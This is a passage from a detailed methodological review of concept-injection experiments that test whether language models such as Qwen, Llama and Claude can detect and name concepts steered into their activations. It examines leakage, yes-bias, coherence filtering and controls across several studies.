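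*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tries to score leakage separately, using models that process images. The model fills in three fields: the main object in the picture (SEEN), yes or no for whether a concept was injected (INJECTED), and the injected concept (THOUGHT). A trial counts as clean introspection if the model reports an injection and names the concept under THOUGHT but not under SEEN. The researchers also compare each THOUGHT answer with an unrelated concept to estimate how often answers match by chance.

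This design detects when a vector is so strong that the model writes "airplane" in every field. But if the picture shows a laptop, the model has another possible answer for the SEEN field and nothing similar for the THOUGHT field. Leakage could therefore put "airplane" in only the THOUGHT field and still count as clean introspection.

### Steering while the model answers

Vogel's main objection is that Sridharan left steering on while the model answered. Vogel checked the code and found that it steers every position after the injection point. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had switched steering off before the question. Vogel argues that switching it off removes much of the noise in the yes–no logits and makes a correct name much harder to attribute to leakage.

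The objection is strongest for naming, because Sridharan's setup can't distinguish a model that recognizes oceans from one that the vector is steering into talking about oceans. It also limits the mismatch result. Matched and mismatched trials contain similar amounts of noise, but enough noise during the answer could hide a small effect of content in both.

Leaving steering on while the model answers is less convincing as a complete explanation of the weakened answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, injections confined to one earlier sentence still shifted answers to the detection and factual questions equally. Switching steering off before the answer may reduce the side effect, but each study still has to measure what remains.

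Sridharan's models also differ from the ones that produced the strongest positive results. *Same size, different mind* found introspection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for code but not in the chat model of the same size, so a null result in one does not predict the result in the other. Sridharan agrees that the experiments would have to be repeated on Claude to be decisive, which outside researchers can't do because they can't read or alter its activations.

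## Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B: noticing an injection without knowing its content

The mismatch test in *Introspection or entropy?* couldn't distinguish models that notice an injection without knowing its content from models that merely become less likely to answer "no". The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald argue that two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, do notice the injection.

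*Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* concluded that the models detect some injections directly, without inferring them from the text. The revised version, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, no longer relies on the comparison behind that conclusion, but still claims that the models can detect an injection without knowing its content.

### Detection rates for 821 concepts

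Lederman and Mahowald added 771 common nouns, such as "banana", "lawyer" and "wisdom", to the 50 words from Lindsey's experiment. They used the standard prompt and switched off Qwen's thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Claude 3 Haiku graded the answers.

Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent answers, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. The models correctly named the injected concept much less often. Qwen did so 10.5% of the time at layer 65 of 94, and Llama 4.5% of the time at layer 50 of 126, even though the grading instructions were lenient enough to accept "cold" for "snow".

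Neither model reported an injection in its control runs, but with only 30 and 50 runs, the true false positive rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. Detection rates at the best layers are far above those limits, but the rates at the worst layers, 3.6% and 4.3%, are below them. Lederman and Mahowald also chose the Llama injection strengths partly based on detection rates. They left strengths 3 to 6 out of the main results because detection stayed below 25% even at the best layer.

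All of these rates exclude answers that the grader judged incoherent. There is a good reason for this, since a string of repeated words neither claims nor denies anything. But the filter also changes the denominator, as these invented counts show:

| | Moderate strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coherent answers | 900 | 200 |
| Coherent answers that claim detection | 180 | 80 |
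| Rate among coherent answers | 20% | 40% |
| Rate among all trials | 18% | 8% |

At the higher strength, the filtered rate doubles although the number of claims falls by more than half. The bottom row shows how often an injection leads to a readable report.

Keeping only the coherent answers also biases the sample of trials. A vector that barely disturbs the model is more likely to leave the answer coherent, and probably less likely to produce a "yes". If so, the filter would lower the detection rate rather than raise it.

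The filter matters most at late layers and high strengths. Most rates for a given layer and strength are based on 700 to 800 coherent answers out of 821. Qwen's coherence was high in its early and middle layers at low to moderate strengths, and collapsed only from layer 80 upward at strength 6. Llama's coherence fell sharply in late layers at the strengths used for the main results. Lederman and Mahowald accepted a strength for Llama if at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer, so a rate could be based on as few as about 41 answers.

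### Similar questions with nothing to detect

Steering rarely produced a false "yes" on Lederman and Mahowald's factual questions, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia. But those questions are very different from the detection question. For a closer comparison, the researchers told Qwen that half of the trials would involve some other experience and asked whether it was having that experience. The experiences included having hands, feeling touch, seeing mental images and seeing the user's face. In another control, they kept the original introduction about injected thoughts but asked, "Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind?"

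At one setting, the steered model answered that it could feel its hands 29% of the time. It agreed that Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in up to 16.3% of answers, but always answered "no" without steering. Steering therefore makes Qwen more likely to affirm strange claims in this kind of conversation, an effect the factual questions mostly did not detect.

Qwen still reported injected thoughts more often than it reported hands or any of the other experiences with injections at layers 20 to 30, the only layers at which Lederman and Mahowald asked about those experiences. Agreement with the cow question peaked at layer 30 and declined in later layers, while detection rates at the same strengths were mostly between 30% and 60%.

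The 29% and 53.9% "yes" rates are only about 1 logit apart, since they correspond to yes–no logit differences of −0.9 and +0.2. If the unsteered model is 1 logit less firm in denying injected thoughts than in denying that it has hands, steering could produce both rates by shifting both answers equally toward "yes". The control runs can't exclude this, because "yes" probabilities of 1% and 0.4%, which are also about 1 logit apart, would both usually give zero "yes" answers in 30 runs. The gap is larger for the cow question, at about 1.8 logits.

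Lederman and Mahowald suggest that steering makes the model more open to unusual claims in general, but that the model affirms plausible ones more readily. A claim that a thought was injected is more plausible than a claim that the model has hands, because an experimenter can inject a thought into a language model but can't give it hands. They consider the pattern consistent with some real access to internal states, but it doesn't require any, because plausibility would also make the model's initial "no" less firm.

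The better evidence comes from the logit lens. On trials where the models ended up denying an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was between a million and a trillion times higher than without steering, so the last layers must have undone most of the difference. On the factual questions, steering mostly favored "no".

A millionfold rise is about 14 logits, but the exact size may mean little because the logit lens applies the final layer's conversion to the residual stream at earlier layers, where it is not yet in the right form. The contrast between the two kinds of question is more informative, since it is evidence against a push toward "yes" on every question. Compression could still contribute if the normal preference for "no" in those layers is much stronger on the detection question. The comparison also uses the distant factual questions, and the same measurement on the hands and cow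 questions would be a stricter test.

### Probability matching and another model's injection

In the first version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald tried to distinguish two of the routes to a "yes". One is the odd-input route, which they call probability matching, where a steered model infers an injection from the low probability it assigns to the prompt. The other is direct access, where the model would detect its altered state directly.

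To tell these apart, they steered a model while showing it a transcript of the standard conversation with another model, and asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into that other model. The words in the transcript are just as unexpected as before, so a model that relied only on the text should report an injection in the other model as often as in itself.

Each model's reports about itself exceeded its reports about the other model by the largest margin at layers 25 to 35 in Qwen and 40 to 50 in Llama. In later layers, reports about the other model became more common, and at some injection strengths they outnumbered the model's reports about itself. The first version of the paper interpreted the difference in the earlier layers as evidence of direct access.

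A defender of probability matching could argue that models are more cautious about making this claim for someone else. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald primed the model by replacing its scripted "Ok." with the injected concept, so that it answered the researcher's explanation of the experiment with "Blood." If probability matching is right, this odd answer should produce false positives in an unsteered model, and more of them when the question is about the model itself.

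The unsteered models reported no injections in themselves, but when the same exchange was presented as another model's, Qwen reported an injection 58% of the time and Llama 29%.

Priming should also have reduced detection in steered models, because steering toward blood makes "Blood." less surprising. When Qwen judged another model's transcript, steering lowered its detection rate as expected, from 58% to as little as 34% with injections at layer 45. But when steered models were asked about themselves, priming raised detection by up to 17 percentage points in Qwen and 13 in Llama.

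Lederman and Mahowald then checked whether prompt length could explain the gap in their original comparison, which they had attributed to direct access. The prompt about another model was much longer because it contained the whole transcript. They wrote equally long prompts that presented the transcript as the model's own conversation. One asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into the model, and another told the model to answer based on its "current internals". Detection in the early layers was about as low as with the prompt about another model, so the gap seems to come mainly from prompt length.

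Lederman and Mahowald also tried the reverse, a short prompt about another model. It addressed Qwen by name and asked about injections into "Chat", a separate participant. Qwen reported injections into Chat far more often than with the long prompt, though in many cases still clearly less often than it reported injections into itself. This remaining difference favors direct access, but they trust it less than they once would have, because the results depend so heavily on wording and the model had never seen a conversation with a "Chat" role.

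The revision also reinterprets reports about another model, which the first version used to measure how often a model infers an injection from odd text. It now treats them as a sign of yes-bias, since the steered model has no evidence about what happened to the other model. Where these reports are as frequent as the model's reports about itself, the revision considers the self-reports doubtful evidence of introspection.

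But a model could also answer "yes" to the third-person question because it noticed something unusual in its own activations and attributed it to the only model it was asked about. The experiment can't distinguish this from a "yes" given without detecting anything, so researchers have had to use other designs to find out whether a model can tell changes to its activations from changes to its input.

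Prompt length affects only part of the priming evidence. The model gave no false positives when asked about itself and 58% when asked about another model, but this again compares a short prompt with a long one. Detection also rose when "Blood." replaced "Ok.", and because those prompts were otherwise identical, this result is still evidence against probability matching. It is weaker evidence against a general side effect. An out-of-place "Blood." gives the model a reason to say "yes", and that reason may change its answer only when steering has weakened its tendency to say "no".

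### Why the name seems to come from somewhere else

When Qwen claimed to detect an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. The share exceeded 85% for injections of moderate strength at layers 20 to 35, roughly the layers where its detection had looked most like direct access.

Qwen tends to say "apple" even without steering. When Lederman and Mahowald asked the unsteered model to "Name a word", it gave "apple" a probability of 96.9%. When they asked the steered model whether it had a special interest in fruits, it said "yes" 22.7% of the time. Llama gave "apple" a probability of only 0.01% on the "Name a word" prompt, yet "apple" was also its most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Llama's guesses therefore need further explanation, perhaps an effect of the steering itself.

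Lederman and Mahowald compare this to psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's account of how people explain their own behavior. Shoppers in one of their studies tended to choose the rightmost of several garments, then attributed their choice to the quality of the fabric. Similarly, a model that detects a disturbance may give a plausible-sounding cause. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report similar guesses from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*.

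A default guess doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the content, because it could hide a weak signal. In the priming experiment, putting the injected word in the transcript raised correct naming from 10.5% to 30.9% at layer 65 in Qwen and from 4.5% to 17.1% at layer 50 in Llama. Lederman and Mahowald take this as a sign that the models detect an anomaly first and then work out its content by other means, such as the visible word.

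vgel and colleagues point out that the result also fits their own finding that a model unable to name a concept freely can pick it from a list. The model may hold some information about the content and need a candidate to compare it with. But "Blood." is also the most conspicuous word in the conversation, and a model that knew nothing about the injection might guess it for that reason. Priming with a concept other than the injected one would separate these explanations. If the model named the visible word just as often, it would be reading the answer off the page.

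In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt, so the vector was inactive while the model wrote its answer. At strength 6, the detection rate among coherent answers hardly changed, but the model correctly mentioned the concept far less often. The drop was largest for injections in middle and late layers, where correct mentions had been most common. Much of the correct naming therefore depended on the vector being active during the answer, as concept leakage predicts.

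The unchanged detection rate is less informative because the vector was still active at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. Any shift in the scores for "yes" and "no" would have affected that token as before. The experiment rules out only that Qwen needs steered text in its answer to claim a detection.

Wrong names also appeared earlier in the answer than correct ones. Lederman and Mahowald ran four more repetitions at layers 20, 25, 30 and 35, with strengths 5 and 6. "Apple" and other wrong names appeared after about 12 words at every setting, while correct names appeared after about 15 words with injections at layer 20 and about 43 at layer 35. Of the 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength, only nine produced the correct name consistently.

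Lederman and Mahowald infer that Qwen defaults to "apple" early unless the steering is strong enough to push it toward something else. The longer an answer continues without a guess, the more opportunities there are for the vector to introduce the concept. If Qwen could already identify the concept when it answered "yes", it would probably not take another 40 words to name it, though a weak signal that becomes usable only gradually could cause some delay.

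Detection and naming are also separable in other models. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), a study of language models that carry a running memory instead of relying only on attention, started each model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought." Mamba-3 then ranked the right concept first for 49 of 101 words, and Nemotron did so for 93 of 99. Neither model had to detect anything, and the study does not treat the result as evidence that they could.

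*Did I See It or Think It?* contains a similar case and a counterexample. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones, so its answer depended on the direction of the vector. Yet it named the exact concept in 3.3% of trials. It did so more often, in 8.7% of trials, when the researchers steered it the same way and just asked for the first word that came to mind. Gemma 3 27B reported 44.7% of injections and named the exact concept in 31.3%, but it named the concept in only 3.3% when asked for the first word.

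Gemma's result is hard to explain if detecting an injection never gives a model information about its content. But a baseline for leakage depends on the wording of the question used to measure it. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, the unsteered Qwen answered "apple" with a probability of 96.9% when given "Name a word" and 2.1% when given "Name the first word that comes to mind". An injected concept could similarly leak into answers to a question about injected thoughts but not into answers to a question about the first word that comes to mind.

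### A failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B

An independent researcher could not reproduce Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B. The main test used two concepts, five injection strengths and two versions of the prompt, with 20 trials of each combination. None of the 400 trials succeeded, and the 80 control trials produced no false positives.

At low strengths, Llama wrote coherent text that did not mention the concept. At high strengths, it named the concept reliably, but the text was nonsense. With the vector for capital letters, for example, it wrote "caps" over and over. The change came at a strength of about 11 for that vector and somewhat lower for "love". The researcher suspected that a narrow range in between might allow a coherent and correct report, but found no successes when testing closely spaced strengths around the crossover, or at three other layers.

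On the face of it, this contradicts the detection rate of up to 31.7% in the same model. But the two studies differ in several ways:

| | Lederman and Mahowald | Failed replication |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 821 nouns | "Love" and writing in capitals |
| Layers | Eight depths; largest excess over the third-person control at 40 to 50 | 84, then 70, 90 and 100 |
| Strengths | 7 to 10 in the main results | 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18, then finer steps |
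| Success | A claim of detection, with naming scored separately | A claim, the right name, no earlier clue in the text, and coherence throughout |
| Denominator | Coherent answers | All trials |

Differences in scoring explain much of the conflict. A model that says "yes" and then "apple" counts as a detection in Lederman and Mahowald's study and as a failure in the replication. Even with a lenient grader, Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama named the concept correctly in only 4.5% of coherent answers at layer 50. The rule against earlier clues is also hard to meet if correct names tend to come late, as they did in Qwen.

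But scoring alone may not be enough. Perhaps 120 of the 400 trials used strengths below the crossover. If each had a 4.5% chance of success, they would produce about five successes on average, and the chance of none would be below 1%.

The choice of layers could explain the rest. The researcher picked layer 84 because Claude did best about two-thirds of the way through its layers, but Llama's most promising layers were 40 to 50, and none of the replication's injections were that early. In Lederman and Mahowald's data, injections in Llama's late layers also sharply reduced coherence at the strengths needed for detection. The replication may have used layers where no injection strength affects Llama while keeping its output readable.

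Two concepts are also a very small sample. Neither "love" nor writing in capitals was among the 821 nouns, and writing in capitals is a style, which people wouldn't naturally call a thought. Even 200 trials with one concept provide little evidence about others. The researcher chose these two because they had worked for Lindsey, but a concept that Claude reports easily may be hard for Llama to report.

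The steering strengths in the two studies can't be compared directly. But the replication tested strengths ranging from those with no visible effect to those that produced nonsense, so it is unlikely to have missed a wide window at the layers it tested.

It also ran a quantized copy of Llama, which stores numbers rounded to 8 bits instead of 16, because the full model wouldn't fit on affordable rented hardware. The researcher warns that this rounding might distort the residual stream. The vectors still changed the text at high strengths, so the rounding didn't stop them from acting, but it could have erased a fainter signal that detection depends on. The researcher also raises a difference in the software that adds the vectors as a possible explanation.

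The researcher tentatively concludes that introspection of the kind Lindsey measured comes from Anthropic's training, at the scale of its largest models. The null result is consistent with that idea, but also with Llama noticing some injections without being able to name them. One could find out whether the two studies disagree about detection by running the replication's code at layers 40 to 50 with a few dozen of the 821 nouns, and counting claims of detection separately from correct names.

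## Telling altered activations from odd text

An injection changes a model's activations but not its prompt, and the model may not be able to distinguish this from a change to the prompt. A "yes" to the detection question could mean only that something seems off, as it would with a bizarre prompt. Lederman and Mahowald's priming result counts against one version of this worry, probability matching, in which a steered model infers an injection from text it finds improbable. The result doesn't show that a model can tell an altered activation from an altered prompt. Testing this requires tasks in which the two call for different answers.

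### Copying a sentence with a concept injected over it

Concept vectors come from activations on text, so Lindsey asked whether injecting one simply makes Claude hallucinate text about the concept. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and injected an unrelated concept, such as bread, at the sentence's tokens. In one prompt, Lindsey asked what word the model was thinking about while reading the sentence. In another, Lindsey asked it to repeat the sentence and counted only exact copies as correct. To score the first answer, a second model chose the closest match from the injected concept and nine random words, so chance was 10%.

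Across 50 pairs of sentences and concepts, Opus 4.1 could do both, but only at intermediate strengths and in some layers. The best layer was again about two-thirds of the way up. Every Claude model did well above chance at its best setting, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

The injection therefore doesn't replace the sentence with text about bread. But exact copying is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an injection two-thirds of the way up the model can't affect the keys and values that lower layers compute for the sentence, and those may be all the model needs to copy it. Lindsey also finds the result unsurprising, since earlier research found that middle and late layers represent more abstract things than the words themselves.

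The naming half avoids yes-bias, because "yes" isn't a possible answer. However, the model has to say some word, and the stored traces of the injection make "bread" more likely. It never has to say that the thought was foreign or unexpected. Asking for any word at all, without mentioning thoughts, would show how much of the naming is leakage. The Opus models also did much worse when Lindsey removed the instruction "Answer immediately".

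### Disowning a word the model didn't choose

In a related experiment, Lindsey asked Claude for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, then wrote that part of the reply for it, which is called prefilling. The prefilled word was random, such as "bread" after an unrelated sentence. In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether Claude had meant to say the word, and Claude usually said that it was an accident.

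Lindsey then injected the concept of the prefilled word at the tokens of the sentence before the prefill. Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and sometimes invented a reason why it had come to mind. In the "bread" example, the model called its explanation bizarre and backed away from it, but Lindsey still counted the response as accepting the word.

Two controls make this result more informative than a yes/no detection test. In one, Lindsey injected a random concept instead of the matching one. In the other, Lindsey injected the matching concept after the prefill, during the later question, and the model still disowned the word.

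In a yes/no detection test, "yes" is the right answer to every injection, so anything that weakens a "no" improves the score. In Lindsey's prefill test, the question, the prefilled word and the model's usual denial stay the same whichever concept is injected. A yes-bias or compression toward zero should therefore make the model accept "bread" about as often after injecting volcanoes as after injecting bread. The matching concept had a larger effect, so the content of the injection mattered. The fourteen open-weight models in *Introspection or entropy?* showed no such difference when asked directly about a named concept. The later injection also rules out a simple kind of leakage, in which any trace of bread near the question makes the model more likely to accept the word.

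Lindsey interprets the result as the model checking an earlier intention. The model could instead judge whether "bread" suits the sentence as represented after the injection. Injecting the concept of bread may make the sentence seem partly about bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable answer to have given. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between recomputing the likely answer from the text and consulting a stored intention. The copying test shows that the injection preserves the words of the sentence, but not that it preserves their meaning.

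Varying the sentence would help to tell altered activations from odd text. If a sentence that mentions a bakery made Claude accept "bread" just as readily, the injection could be acting like an edit to the prompt. Lindsey's controls vary the vector but not the sentence. The injection worked best at a layer slightly past the model's halfway point and had no effect at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts, so success at one task doesn't show that the model used the same process in the other.

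### Adding a prompt that pushes the same concept

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, made the missing comparison for the detection question. They point out that in Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so correct answers can't show which of the two a model is reporting. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt itself pushed a concept with statements such as "You are obsessed with" sushi and "You can't stop thinking about" it. These prompts may put the model in an unusual state, but the experimenters don't directly alter its activations.

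The main results covered the open-weight models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B. An appendix added Llama 3.1 8B, and a revision added Qwen3-32B. The experiments used 32 concepts, including apples, Zurich and patience. In the two-way version, a model could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened. In the three-way version, the prompt described both kinds of manipulation, and the model had to choose among injected thought, manipulated prompt and control. It answered with a number, and the researchers varied the order of the options.

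With two options, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma behaved much as Claude had. They detected some injections and rarely reported one on control trials. But they also reported injections on gaslight trials. Llama 3.1 8B reported an injection on 32.9% of gaslight trials, almost as often as on real injection trials (35.8%), although it also reported one on 19.6% of control trials. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection.

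This confusion is hard to interpret because "manipulated prompt" was not an available answer. A model that has read that it can't stop thinking about sushi, and knows that researchers may be injecting thoughts, could reasonably conclude that they had injected this one. The three-way version is fairer. When the prompt stated the task as an instruction, Llama 3.1 70B was near chance and mostly answered "injected thought", while Gemma mostly answered "control". The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's answers to a more conversational prompt.

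| What the researchers did | Answered "control" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the gaslight text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure, because the model called real injections "injected thought" and "manipulated prompt" about equally often. Comparing the two conditions is more favorable to the model, which answered "injected thought" more than twice as often after an injection as after the gaslight text. Results varied widely across concepts, with a standard deviation of about 15 points on injection trials, but averaging over 32 concepts reduces the uncertainty to about 3 points. The model's answers therefore carried some information about which manipulation had taken place, at least with this prompt and at the setting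 that gave the most correct answers.

Compression alone is unlikely to explain the middle row, because it would pull each of the three answers toward one third, and "control" fell well below that. The vector could still have affected the answer scores in some other way, since the researchers steered the last tokens of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer.

Llama 3.1 8B is a clearer case of confusion. It answered "injected thought" on 30.3% of injection trials, 30.1% of gaslight trials and 28.5% of control trials, so its answers gave almost no information about the type of trial.

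The gaslight text in the bottom row of the table, a page of statements about sushi, is in the prompt, so a model can recognize it without introspection. Yet Llama 3.1 70B called more than half of the trials with this text controls, and Qwen2.5-72B, given the same prompt, called all of them controls. These models probably misunderstood the task or don't regard such statements as manipulation, so their errors on those trials are weak evidence about their access to their own activations.

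### What the three-way test could establish

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which requires a report to depend on information from internal states that the input alone couldn't supply. They grant that concept injection meets this condition by design, since the input doesn't change. The second is second-order computation, which requires the model to represent something about its own representations, such as "my normal state was altered".

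Accuracy can't establish the second condition. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation passes a threshold. The rule could detect injections reliably and would depend on the activations, but it wouldn't monitor them as its own states. They also compare detection to judging the sentiment of a review, which is also read from a model's activations but isn't called introspection.

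Even a perfect score on the three-way test would not meet this standard, as they acknowledge, because the test measures only whether reports follow injections in particular. As stronger evidence, they want an internal feature that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model uses, for instance to hedge its answers. They also want cases that separate the feature from its usual trigger. For example, if a model seems to detect injections by the length of its activations, researchers could test it with unusually long activations but no injection, and with injections that leave the length normal.

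### When the input gives the label away

The same paper reexamines a task in which nobody steers the model, so steering's side effects can't arise. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of behavior, some of them ethical violations, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". The model saw examples with labels computed from its own activations, then had to predict the labels of new ones. The procedure resembles biofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own heart rate or muscle tension.

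To compute the labels, Ji-An and colleagues trained a classifier to detect ethical violations from the activations and split its scores into two groups. But a model could then do well by working out that the labels track ethics, without consulting its activations. Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier, so its scores still measured a direction in the model's activations, but one unrelated to ethics. The accuracy of both Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell close to what they would get by always giving the more common label.

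The drop shows that the original success didn't require access to activations. The models could still have such access and do worse because an arbitrary direction is harder to learn from examples or because later layers barely use it.

For labels based on the main directions of variation in the activations, the researchers instead trained simple classifiers, as a check, on the word embeddings alone, before the network had processed them. These classifiers generally predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

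They applied the same check to a task by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a model predicts how strongly it favors a fact it has learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, or a false claim in the prompt, such as Rome being the capital. With three possible labels, chance was 33%. On a balanced test set, Llama 3 70B predicted its own labels correctly 47% of the time for the learned fact and 39% for the false claim. Classifiers that saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the sentence or any sign of a conflict, scored 49 to 50% and 51 to 54%, respectively.

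### Replies to the anomaly argument

Singh and colleagues had no access to Claude's activations, and their models differ from it in relevant ways. Qwen2.5-72B barely detected injections in the two-way test, so its failure in the three-way test adds little evidence. The injection strength that worked best in that test was also the highest they tried, so the injections may have been too weak. In Llama 3.1 70B, injections worked best at layer 2 of 80, compared with about two-thirds of the way through Claude's layers. A vector added at layer 2 passes through nearly the whole network, much as an unusual word would, so it may be especially hard to tell from odd text. Claude could also fail the three-way test, but the results from these models don't show whether it would.

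Confusing two causes also doesn't show that a model lacks an internal signal. Someone can feel dizzy without knowing whether the cause is an ear infection or a new drug. The text on injection trials is ordinary, so any increase in the rate of reports must come from the activations. For this reason, Zou and colleagues don't treat anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection. They argue that noticing an internal change meets Lindsey's criteria if the report depends on the change, the change reaches the answer internally, and the report isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Their disagreement with Singh and colleagues is therefore partly about which processes count as introspection.

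Zou and colleagues also have evidence that their three models don't respond to just any anomaly. In their ten-word location task, random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors led the models to name a position, rather than answer "none", about as often as no injection at all:

| Model | Random vector injected | Nothing injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 30.0% |
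| Gemma 3 12B | 4.6% | 6.7% |

With 180,000 injected trials per model, a sizable effect would have been hard to miss. A detector that responds to every large disturbance should have responded to these injections.

Zou and colleagues' evidence about odd text is weaker. When they swapped a new word into the list without an injection, the models picked it in only 0.87% to 11.13% of trials. But a random word isn't out of place in a list of unrelated words, and they note that the control doesn't measure how well the models detect anomalies of meaning in general. It shows that a new word isn't enough to cause a report, but the gaslight text is far more intrusive than a single word.

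They also partly answer the demand for second-order computation. They replaced the outputs of the heads that influence whether the model reports a position with outputs from a run without an injection. Position reports became rarer, and supplying the correct location through the router heads didn't fully restore them, so the model doesn't translate the location alone directly into an answer. But having separate mechanisms for reporting and location doesn't establish second-order computation. A fire alarm can have one circuit that controls whether it rings and another that shows which floor is affected, and neither represents the alarm's own condition.

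### Asking an outside reader

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, subjects memorized pairs of words meant to influence their later answers, then said which pairs had influenced them. People who had not taken part guessed which pairs would have an influence. Their guesses were close to what the subjects said, but neither matched the pairs' real effects. The subjects seemed to be reasoning about themselves as a stranger would.

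The corresponding control for concept injection would use a second, unsteered model as an outside reader. A researcher would give it the text from trials with and without an injection, explain the experiment, and ask whether steering took place and what the concept was. If the reader did as well as the steered model, the steered model's report would not require access to its activations. The text would have to stop before the steered model claims or denies an injection, because otherwise the reader could repeat that answer.

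A reader of this kind would catch artifacts that appear in the text. Opus 4.1 mentioned its "typical amphitheaters" before it recognized the injection, and anyone who had read that far could have made the same inference. Qwen3-235B often took about 40 words to name a concept correctly. Showing a reader only the words before the name could reveal whether they already gave the concept away.

Self-corrections are another visible clue. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes steered models that break off an answer and start again. When the researchers had Claude 4.5 Haiku check 7,892 unsteered answers, it found no restarts. Anyone who knew this, including a model reading its own answer, could therefore treat a restart on similar prompts as strong evidence of steering.

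The control would miss anything that happens before the model writes its first word. In a yes/no test, the text before the answer is identical with and without an injection, so the reader can only guess and will be right half the time. The steered model can beat that without any introspection. In the Llama 3.1 8B test by Hahami and colleagues, for example, injection raised the probability of "yes" from about 2% to 32%, but the shift was just as large on factual questions. If half the trials contain an injection, a model with those probabilities answers correctly about 65% of the time, 15 points more than the reader, only because the injection made it less likely to say "no". A lead over an outside reader is therefore weak evidence of introspection unless the researchers also measure the shift on unrelated questions.

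No concept injection study appears to have run this control, though several experiments come close. In Lederman and Mahowald's third-person test, the model judging another model's transcript is itself steered, so its answers are subject to the same side effects. The classifiers that Singh and colleagues trained on word embeddings are outside readers in a sense, but they were used for tasks without steering.

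The nearest experiment is in *Don't Ask* (2026), which tested whether certain directions in activation space had their intended meanings. For each of 20 user messages per model, the researchers generated two short answers, steered in opposite directions along the same vector, and a separate model had to pick the one steered upward. Its accuracy rose with steering strength for 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept, even though the researchers used only strengths that kept the text well formed. An outside reader can therefore detect steering in text that would pass a coherence filter. But comparing two answers steered in opposite directions is easier than judging a single one, and the researchers didn't ask the steered models whether they had noticed anything, so the result doesn't show how a model's own report would compare with an outside reader's judgment.

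## Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: steering switched off before the question

In the blog post *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (also known as *qwen introspection*), Vogel (2025) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during a message before the question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then repeated the experiment with more concepts, prompts and control questions.

### Confining the vector to earlier text

Both studies follow the same steps:

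1. A first user message explains the experiment, and the researchers write the model's reply for it, an empty pair of brackets. While the model processes this text, they add a concept vector at layers 21 to 42, the middle third of the network.
2. They keep the resulting keys and values and remove the vector.
3. The unsteered model processes a second message, which asks whether it detects an injected thought in its previous message. The researchers also write the start of its answer, "The answer is".
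4. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.

The words are the same with and without an injection, so the model can't infer anything from odd wording. No vector acts directly on its choice between "yes" and "no" either, so the injection can affect the answer only through the stored keys and values.

However, the steered message contains the instructions, so an injection may disturb the model's memory of them, including anything that would normally lead it to say "no". The wording adds to this problem. According to the message, injections happen on half of the trials, but every trial includes the sentence "A concept has been injected into this message". An unsteered model that answers "no" contradicts that sentence. If an injection caused the model to give the sentence more weight, "yes" would become more likely without the model detecting anything.

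In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) used a similar design, with a vector for positive and negative feelings, and tested whether steering disturbed the models' memory. They asked models to repeat a steered passage word for word. Most did so about as accurately as without steering, but Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B got substantially worse at high steering strengths. So steering stored text can leave the memory of its words intact, but researchers have to check this for each model and strength.

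### From 0.150% to 0.522%

With the cat vector at strength 20, Qwen still answered that there had been no injected thought, but Vogel found that the probability of "yes" had risen from 0.150% to 0.522%. With the bread vector, it rose to 0.193%.

Godet objected that this could be noise pulling the yes–no difference toward zero. To produce the cat result, noise would have to shrink the difference by only about a fifth, from −6.5 to −5.25.

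The result was harder to dismiss when Vogel used a longer prompt, which added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a passage explaining that a transformer can access its earlier internal states. Injecting "cat" now raised the probability of "yes" from 0.757% to 53.1%, and injecting "bread" raised it to 20.2%. When Vogel used the same prompt with unrelated questions whose answer is "no", injecting "cat" raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.001% to 0.005%.

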